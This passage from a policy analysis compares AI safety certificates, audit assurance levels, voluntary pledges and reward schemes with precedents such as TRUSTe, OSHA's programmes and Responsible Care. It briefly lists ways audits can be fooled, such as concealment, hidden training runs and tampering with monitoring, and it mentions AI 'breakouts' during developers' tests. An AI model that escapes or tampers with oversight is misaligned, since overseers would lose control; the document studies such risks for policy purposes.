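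These tests make AIUC-1 more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001 for a vendor with an unsafe product, because an agent that leaks data can fail them even if the vendor's paperwork is good. AIUC-1 is weaker on the dangers that most concern frontier developers. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the controls on catastrophic misuse call for companies to "implement or document guardrails", which a written description alone might satisfy.

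AIUC also insures vendors and their customers (Insurance Journal, 2025). Unlike most certifiers, it therefore has an incentive to test agents properly. That incentive applies only to insured losses, so it gives AIUC little reason to test for catastrophes that insurers refuse to cover.

The certificate's early holders sell finished products. LRQA, a certification body, names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs, which make agents for office tasks, customer service and speech. The coding company Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey have also announced certificates, and *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports one for Fieldguide, which makes software for accountants. None of these six is a frontier developer. According to Harvey, security executives from Microsoft, Google Cloud and Meta advised on the standard, but this does not commit their companies to following it. An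 agent's certificate also does not bind the developer of the model inside it.

### Whether customers pay for certificates

Most of the evidence that AI certificates bring commercial benefits comes from companies that hold them or sell help in getting them. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification*, Moras writes that businesses need stronger evidence of how agents behave under pressure, and that 70 per cent of the Fortune 500 use Cursor. These companies were presumably customers before Cursor was certified, so the certificate's value would lie mainly in keeping them or selling them more. Bright Defense quotes an executive at the data company Snowflake who said that AWS's certification gave Snowflake confidence in AWS as a supplier, but neither example measures additional sales.

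ElevenLabs reports a more concrete benefit. According to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the company credits its AIUC-1 certificate with allowing "leading insurers" to underwrite AI-specific cover for the first time. If insurers do refuse uncertified vendors, this benefit is excludable. Its value would depend on how many customers require their vendors to carry such insurance.

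Older online labels offer better evidence. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, cites research finding that merchants on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers if they had a seal. He also notes that a website can show its seal to randomly chosen visitors and count how many more of them register or buy. Hundreds of sites renewed their seals every year, so they probably found that the seals worked. AI vendors that sell through a web page could run the same experiment, though it would be harder for those that negotiate a few large contracts.

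### What an auditor would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which requires more access than the one below:

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Duration and rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
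|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system's outputs, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Deliberate concealment, or practice that differs from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of release decisions, and staff in several departments | Months, $1m or more | Hidden models or training runs, and problems outside the samples |
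| AAL-3, high | The inner workings of every model, training data, all relevant staff and their messages about safety | Several years, several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and tests of the chips | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

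Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. Some of the group work for organisations that assess AI models, and two work for AIUC.

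The levels affect how well a certificate separates safe developers from unsafe ones. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so a dishonest developer can pass about as easily as an honest one. At AAL-3, a dishonest developer would have to deceive auditors who can read its messages and examine every training run.

An accurate audit of one product can also mislead. A developer has many models at once, including internal ones with fewer restrictions, and the auditors may examine only the best-behaved. The breakouts of 2026 happened during developers' own tests, which an AAL-1 audit of a released product would not have covered.

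Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a frontier developer. A $1m AAL-2 audit would add 5% to the $20m that the developer in the earlier example spent on compliance. Confidentiality is a larger concern, because the same auditors might also work for the developer's rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where a separate team reviews confidential files in a closed room and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them.

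### TRUSTe and the websites it certified

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal from the late 1990s, and its customers included Microsoft and eBay, which displayed it. Edelman tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than other sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that examined websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave a new email address to each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check them for spyware.

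Edelman's sample was about half a million of the most visited websites, as of early 2006:

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. One holder, Direct Revenue, made advertising software known for installing itself without consent and disguising itself as a printer driver. Complex sites have more ways to fail an automated test, so Edelman repeated the comparison among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms and found that those with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy.

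BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Three of BBBOnLine's sites failed, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites, but the difference is not statistically significant.

The proportion of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members rose from zero in 1998, when it had a few dozen members, to 3.4 per cent in January 2006, when it had 1,554. This fits the explanation that respectable companies built the seal's reputation and worse ones later paid to benefit from it, while users were slow to notice. The trend is less certain than the main comparison because Edelman had no record of sites' earlier behaviour and judged them all by their recent behaviour.

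TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, responding that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Neither figure shows that the sites that passed were trustworthy. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe had never promised, since TRUSTe's rules did not ban spyware or limit how much email a site could send. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users read a seal as a general sign of good conduct. Customers could misread ISO/IEC 42001 in the same way, by taking a certificate for good management as proof of a safe model.

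### OSHA's star workplaces

A government label can have similar problems. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. A workplace with an exemplary safety system gets public recognition and an exemption from routine inspections. Before admitting a workplace, OSHA sends a team of three to five people, who spend about four days touring the site, interviewing staff and checking injury records.

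OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs* reports that injury rates at 1,006 member sites in 2024 were on average 53 per cent below those of their industries. The entry rule could explain much of this gap, because a site must have a below-average injury rate in at least one of the previous three years to join. Suppose that half the sites in an industry have 1.5 injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have 4.5, for an average of three. If only the safer half can join, the members' injury rate will be 50 per cent below average even if the programme prevents no injuries.

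OSHA would have to compare members with similar sites outside the programme to find the programme's own effect. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that OSHA had never done so. OSHA had commissioned a study from Gallup, but only 34 per cent of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers. The programme may still have helped, since employees at one site told GAO that it had fixed hazards they had complained about for years.

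Membership was also hard to lose. GAO looked at 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. Seventeen remained members until their next scheduled review, including one with three fatal accidents. Five others left voluntarily.

OSHA tightened its procedures afterwards, but the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that problems remained. Of 1,834 members, 9 per cent had injury rates above their industry's average, and inspectors had cited another 4 per cent for significant violations. A site with high injury rates could stay in the program for up to six years. OSHA replied that injury rates are only one measure and that the vast majority of members were exemplary.

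The injury figures were unreliable. In GAO's sample, 35 per cent of the sites with usable data had reported an injury rate that differed from the one OSHA found on its visit. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's targets to press workers not to report injuries. An AI certificate that depended on having few incidents would give developers the same reason not to report them.

### Who pays the auditor

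TRUSTe charged its members up to $7,999 a year and earned a fee only when it certified a site. Over ten years it revoked two certificates, and it required no member to change anything in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for negligent approvals and having regulators publish the complaints.

Brundage and colleagues support a ban, like the one in SB 813, on audit fees that depend on the result, but think it insufficient. They also want auditors not to depend on any one client, and mention limits in other fields of 10 or 15 per cent of revenue from a single client. This would be hard in frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20 per cent of its revenue from each, so it would need other business to stay within either limit. For AAL-3 audits, they would require someone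 other than the developer to pay.

A public certifier that does not rely on fees still has a reason to be lenient if it measures its success by membership. OSHA did not depend on payments from members, but it gave its regional offices yearly targets for new sites, and the programme more than doubled in size between 2003 and 2008.

### Shopping for an easy certifier

Strict certifiers can lose customers to lenient ones, as the Senate committee's staff feared would happen under SB 813. By 2006, BBBOnLine's stricter privacy programme had issued only 631 certificates, fewer than half the number of TRUSTe members, and it eventually closed to new applicants.

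Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that guarantee auditors the same access and independence everywhere. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. This new body could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst in its report.

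AIUC-1 also reduces the problem by having AIUC run the technical tests. Applicants can choose among several audit firms, but changing firms does not get them easier tests. The disadvantage is that AIUC also writes the standard and accredits the auditors, as Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out, and it helps applicants prepare. An outside body that inspected AIUC's work would be more likely to notice if AIUC lowered its requirements to win clients.

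### Certificates that outlive the model

A car stays much the same for years after passing a crash test, but an AI developer can change a model's behaviour in an afternoon by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or rewriting its standing instructions, without changing the model itself. Because AIUC-1 requires tests only quarterly, customers may rely for up to three months on a result for a product that has since changed. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can remain valid however many new models a developer introduces, because it doesn't cover any particular model.

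Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each certificate would specify the model version, the safety settings and how the developer offers the model to users. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would lose its status or drop to a lower level until an auditor had reviewed the change. Similarly, an approved aviation company must apply to amend its certificate when changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements.

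It is hard to decide which changes to a model should require a new audit. Developers update models so often that auditing every change would be unworkable, but a series of small updates can add up to a large change. Automatic monitoring could flag differences in behaviour, but experts have not agreed how large a difference should trigger a review. Without an agreed threshold, a developer could call every update minor and keep its certificate for a model that no auditor had tested.

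## Pledges that carry no reward

Companies also make safety pledges for which nobody offers them power, legal protection or a certificate. How well they keep these pledges is the baseline for judging the effect of a reward. If 70 per cent of developers would protect their models from theft anyway, and 75 per cent do so when a government offers land in return, the land has changed the behaviour of only 5 per cent of developers. A company that makes an unrewarded pledge has little but its reputation to gain or lose. AI pledges are only a few years old, but the chemical industry has a much longer record of making similar ones.

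### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of people with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

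As King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the practices required members to keep reducing waste and emissions but let them choose their own targets, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

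American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so outsiders could check whether the programme worked. King and Lenox used reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and branch of the industry.

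Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members, as adverse selection predicts. Larger and better-known companies were also more likely to join. Members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test is weak because few companies joined or left during the period. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement.

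Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so a member of the programme could truthfully advertise large cuts. Only a comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably didn't cause them.

Dirty companies might find it harder to cut emissions whether or not they join, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant being studied. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey may make Dow more likely to join, but it does not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

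One study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions. The method would be unreliable if Dow moved cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana, but that would make membership look better than it was, so it's unlikely to explain the result.

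A pledge to pollute less could lead to more pollution if it reduced outside pressure. King and Lenox call membership a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. They find that non-members improved faster after 1990 while members carried on at their old pace, possibly because campaigners and regulators had shifted their attention to non-members. However, the programme seems to have helped the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King find that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its programme.

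The programme's record on accidents is much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members lowered the estimate to 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Members may have kept the promise about accidents better than the one about pollution because an explosion makes the news and wrecks the company's own plant, whereas few people notice somewhat higher routine emissions.

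### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the pledge no longer required much beyond what the law did. Laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of its original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. In 2002 the association announced that members would need certificates from independent auditors. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. A certificate lasts three years.

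The auditors visit headquarters and plants, read records and interview staff. Like auditors under ISO/IEC 42001, they certify a management system, so a plant can pass without meeting any particular emissions limit. The trade association's *Illustrating Progress & Performance* warns that companies that fail to complete their audits face its "Governance process".

The published version of the study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), finds no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare.

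King is more positive in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he writes that the industry responded constructively to his study with Lenox and that later research suggests its reforms worked. But the article he cites is from 2005, the year certification began, which is too early to measure the audits' effect. He and Lenox had recommended penalties imposed by informed outsiders. The audits brought in informed outsiders, but it's unclear whether they brought penalties. The nuclear industry's INPO had both, because the government could close a plant that ignored it.

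### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies would:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangers before release
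- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights
- encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying them
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research harms to society, such as bias
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered much the same ground. Nobody had the job of checking whether they kept them.

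In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the wording of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers independently scored every answer. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

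| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |
| All 16 | 53.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34 per cent on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. But all 16 published their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models.

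A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. The companies had never promised to publish most of this information, and a detailed account of how they guard their weights could help a thief. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to guard. The scoring was generous in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

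The scores also can't show how much of this the pledge caused, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' conduct before they signed, or the conduct of companies that never signed. They suspect that the first signatories scored higher because their practices already fitted the promises better. If so, part of the 69 per cent reflects what those companies would have done without any pledge.

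The 2023 and 2024 scores still suggest where a reward could have changed behaviour most. Companies had given the least public evidence of keeping their promise to secure model weights, which Biden's land leases required them to do. A reward for publishing a model's capabilities would mostly have rewarded companies for something they already did.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. iDNES.cz (2026) lists the accord's four layers of oversight as internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The internal controls have to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, and are supposed to prevent models from hacking other systems.

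The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. The White House was considering whether to turn it into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

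The companies had no public deadlines until 3 December, when they met members of the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates that the White House published afterwards:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
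| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027, as an aim | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

SpaceX appears on the December list in place of xAI, which signed in September.

These promises are more precise than those of 2023. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, whereas people could disagree about whether it had "empowered" its safety team. The timetable makes less sense, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own. If each writes its own, the accord will repeat the main weakness of Responsible Care, whose members chose their own targets.

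The public may also learn little from the audits. Of the items on the December list, the companies agreed to announce only their process for putting the controls in place. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies report publicly, six months after making a pledge, on what they had done about each promise. Without a similar report, outsiders will know that an auditor exists but not how good its audits are or what it found.

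### Anthropic's promise to pause

Delaying a model is much more expensive than hiring an auditor, and none of the accord's four layers commits a company to do it. Anthropic had made such a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did.

A new version of the policy removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also argued that pausing would make it harder for the company to do safety research on the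 most advanced models.

Gan's model of a three-lab race partly supports this argument. In the model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk, but much less than a common rule would. Anthropic's stronger claim, that pausing alone could do harm, depends on its rivals being less careful than it is. They may be, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing so.

The change also removes the promise when it would matter most, in a close race, when developers are under most pressure to cut testing. No company has a significant lead in a close race, so none would have to pause under a rule like Anthropic's. Anthropic has not entirely given up on slowing down. Duball describes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the loudest voice for pacing frontier development, but Amodei wants the industry to do it together.

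### What a reward would have to add

To see which safety promises a developer would keep for its reputation alone, suppose it would lose $25m in goodwill if the public learned that it had broken one. The costs of delay are the same as in the earlier example.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Chance that a breach becomes public | Expected loss from breaking it | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | $2m | 100% | $25m | Yes |
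| Protect model weights | $15m | 10% | $2.5m | No |
| Delay a model by a month, alone | $80m | 100% | $25m | No |
| Delay a model by a month, with every rival | $7m | 100% | $25m | Yes |

The developer publishes its test results without any reward, so paying it to do so would be a waste of money.

Protecting the weights costs the developer less than the goodwill it could lose, but it breaks the promise because it will probably not be caught. A reward that it loses only if caught is an expensive solution, because with a 10 per cent chance of discovery the reward would have to be worth $125m before the developer spent $15m on security. Inspections that raised the chance of discovery to 60 per cent would achieve the same result with no reward. Even though chemical companies had to report their emissions to the government, researchers took years to show that members of Responsible Care were doing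 no better than outsiders, and AI developers' security is much harder to observe.

Everyone would notice if the developer released its model early, but the $25m of goodwill it would lose is less than the $80m it would lose by delaying. A reward would have to make up the other $55m. The developer would keep the promise for the sake of its reputation if its rivals waited too, but a pledge gives it little reason to expect that they will.

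## Voluntary entry compared with a legal duty

A developer that would not join a standard for its reputation might still join to avoid a law. Environmental economists have studied this choice since the 1990s, because governments often ask polluters to cut emissions voluntarily and warn that they will legislate if the polluters refuse.

### Joining to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator that bargains with a firm while a law is possible but not certain. In the simplest form of the model, the firm accepts a voluntary cost of up to

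chance of the law × what the law would cost the firm.

If a law that would cost a firm $100m has a 30 per cent chance of passing, the firm will spend up to $30m on an agreement that removes the threat.

A reward adds to that amount. Segerson (1998), in *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, studies such a combination for farmers. The government shares the cost of protecting water quality, and threatens controls or taxes if the voluntary approach misses a set goal. In the simple version, with a law that would cost the firm $100m, the two add up like this:

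| Chance of the law | Most the firm will spend, no reward | Most it will spend for a $20m reward | Reward needed for $100m of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $20m | $100m |
| 30% | $30m | $50m | $70m |
| 60% | $60m | $80m | $40m |
| 90% | $90m | $110m | $10m |

A credible threat saves taxpayers money, because every ten points on the chance of a law replace $10m of reward.

Segerson and Miceli find that, with a single firm, there is always an agreement that both sides prefer to waiting to see whether a law passes. The firm generally does more under the agreement when a law is more likely. If a law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

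Suppose that safety spending of *x* million dollars is worth 20√*x* million to the public. The best level is then $100m, which brings $200m of benefits, or $100m after costs. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a law requiring that level, the firm will not agree to spend more than $30m, which yields roughly $80m after costs. The government might settle for much less, because waiting for the legislature is worth $30m (30 per cent of $100m), and an agreement to spend $2.7m would match that. Any amount between $2.7m and $30m leaves both sides better off than waiting, so the result depends on who bargains better.

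The firm can also lobby to make the law less likely. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* treats the chance of a law as the outcome of a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists. It finds that a worthwhile agreement still emerges, though it may be a smaller one. If $5m of lobbying cut the chance of the law from 30 to 20 per cent, the firm's limit would fall by $10m.

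### Free riding on an industry-wide threat

Laws usually bind a whole industry, so each firm would like the others to do the work of heading one off. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 to 16, and will tax both firms at $4 a unit if they miss the target. One firm's profit depends on both firms' choices:

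| | The other firm joins | The other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Join | $96 | $84 |
| Stay out | $100 | $64 |

Each firm would rather stay out if the other joins, but would join if the other stayed out, because cutting four units alone costs less than the tax. One firm therefore makes the whole cut while the other does nothing. The threat of the tax still produces the cut, but the lost profit is $16 instead of the $8 it would be if the firms shared the cut. With a stricter target of 12 units, a lone participant would do no better than under the tax, so both firms might stay out.

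AI is a harder case than pollution. A regulator with a target of 16 units of pollution does not care which firms emit them, but one developer's extra testing does not stop a careless rival's agent from escaping. An agreement that half the industry joins could fully meet a pollution target, while a similar agreement on AI could still leave most of the danger in place.

The threat of a law is even weaker when the standard requires developers to delay. The developer in the earlier example would lose $70m by joining such a standard alone, but only $27m if a law imposed it on everyone, because its rivals would have to wait too. It would therefore rather wait for the law than join, even if the law were certain to pass. A government that wants a voluntary delay would do better with an agreement that takes effect only once every large developer has signed.

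### Commitments that bind only those who make them

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues have studied conditional agreements of this kind in a series of models of AI races. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) pairs up developers from a population of 100. A race lasts 100 rounds on average, and the winner takes a prize of 10,000. In each round the two developers also share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. Taking care lowers a developer's payoff by 1 each round. A careless developer avoids this loss and moves one and a half times as fast, but it risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

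With these values and a 60 per cent chance of disaster, a developer's average payoff per round is:

| | Careful rival | Careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Careless | 61 | 31 |

Two careful developers do better than two careless ones, but each gains by being careless whatever the other does. Developers copy whoever is doing well, so carelessness spreads. This conflict between private and common interest exists whenever the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Developers learn to be careful without help when the chance is higher, and both do better by taking the risk when it is lower.

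Han and colleagues then let developers promise to be careful before a race starts. The promise counts only if both make it. There are five strategies:

- Promise, keep the promise and punish a partner that breaks it.
- Promise and keep it, but leave the punishing to others.
- Promise and cheat.
- Refuse to promise, and be careless openly.
- Refuse to promise, but be careful anyway.

Developers that keep their promises are careful with a partner that has also promised and careless with anyone else. At a 60 per cent chance of disaster, a developer that openly takes risks therefore gets 31 instead of 61 when it meets one of them. Two developers that keep their promises get 51 each, so refusing to promise is no longer the better choice.

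Developers benefit from cheating unless punishment is effective. A punisher slows the cheat down but also loses some speed itself. In the favourable case, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher still wins. If both lose the same amount of speed, the punisher stops completely, the cheat wins, and cheats survive in the population. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results.

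Voluntary commitments work better than blanket regulation when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. A regulator that punishes all carelessness also suppresses it when the risk is low and developers would be better off taking the chance. Under a commitment scheme, developers don't commit when the risk is low, and nobody punishes them. Both policies work when the risk is high, but if punishment is weak, commitments produce more careful behaviour at medium risk than blanket regulation does.

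Two assumptions limit how far this applies to frontier AI. First, a disaster in the model harms only the careless developer, which loses its winnings. Carelessness can therefore be desirable in the model at a 30 per cent chance of disaster, a level no regulator would accept if bystanders might die. Counting bystanders' losses would shrink the range in which blanket regulation does harm. Second, each race has only two contestants. A real developer with one rival inside the agreement and one outside it cannot be careful with one and careless with the other, because it releases the same AI system to everyone. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more contestants but leave commitments among larger groups to later work.

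Rewards avoid over-regulation in a different way. In their earlier paper on incentives, Han and colleagues let a careful developer speed up another careful developer, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, while slowing itself down slightly. This makes careful developers faster without holding back risk-takers where the risk is worth taking. Early access to compute would have the same effect, but the government would pay for it and no rival would have to slow down.

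Later models include the public. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), press coverage damages unsafe developers' reputations. This can make safety worthwhile for developers without government involvement, but not if the reporting is unreliable or if safety or access to the news costs too much. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users decide how closely to monitor a product they use repeatedly, and unsafe developers can persist or even dominate when enforcement is weak.

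### Arbel's case for rewards without a threat

The law professor Yonathan Arbel thinks American policymakers should concentrate on rewards. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that Washington has little appetite for mandates while it sees itself in a race with China, whereas a tax credit asks no senator to vote for restricting an American company. He adds that nobody yet knows what a good mandate would require. Rewards could pay for the research that tells legislators what to write, and strengthen the people inside each company who already care about safety. He proposes four kinds:

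- *Tax credits for safety research*, modelled on the 1983 Orphan Drug Act, which led rich drug companies to work on rare diseases. Arbel sees the same problem of allocation at AI companies. OpenAI, he writes, promised its safety team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured and gave it 1 or 2 per cent.
- *Tax credits for customers* who use certified AI systems, perhaps 10 per cent of the price. Foreign developers would have a reason to qualify too, as foreign appliance makers did when America subsidised efficient appliances.
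- *Government purchasing*. Safety leaders would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data.
- *Prizes*, such as a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, on condition that the winners publish some of their safety practices or tools.

The cost to taxpayers depends on how much of the rewarded work would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer spends $100m a year on safety research, and a 20 per cent credit leads it to spend $110m. The government would then pay $22m for $10m of extra research. If the credit covered only spending above the old level, it would cost $2m. The customers' credit could be far more expensive, since a 10 per cent credit on $50bn of certified AI services would cost $5bn a year. Medals cost almost nothing, but the evidence for them is weaker than Arbel suggests. He cites the low injury rates at OSHA's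 star workplaces, but workplaces need below-average rates to qualify.

Companies might also claim the credit for work that makes their models more capable. Arbel calls this the most serious objection and proposes audits to address it. He also doubts that companies would use elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, because they already have strong reasons to spend on capabilities. But a company could simply relabel research it was going to do anyway, and the label would be hard to challenge because safety research is difficult to distinguish from capability research.

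Finally, a reward does not bind a developer that declines it. Arbel accepts that incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard. He expects them to establish best practices that courts could later treat as reasonable care and legislators could write into law. He also says that the measures "foreclose nothing", but under the threat model a rewards programme may make a law less likely, because it gives companies an argument that none is needed. If a $5m reward cut the chance of a law that would cost a company $100m from 30 to 20 per cent, the most the company would spend on safety would fall from $30m to $25m.

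Governments may choose rewards for the reason Arbel gives and still get little from them. According to Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, programmes that offer firms publicity and modest help can be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. Arbel was writing in April 2026, during what he called a regulatory drought. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The threat of legislation, which looked empty in April, now has some force, although President Trump can still veto a bill and Crowell & Moring consider the scope and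 timing of any law uncertain.

### Duties in force and duties on paper

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, and two federal proposals compete to set a national rule:

| Law or proposal | Who it covers | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500m | Published safety framework and risk analysis, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
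| SB 315, Illinois | Large frontier developers | A framework similar to California's, with yearly independent audits | Enacted, with audits from 2028 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers | A framework similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, House of Representatives | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with duties that grow with the developer's size | Model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | Introduced in July 2026, and one sponsor is rewriting it |
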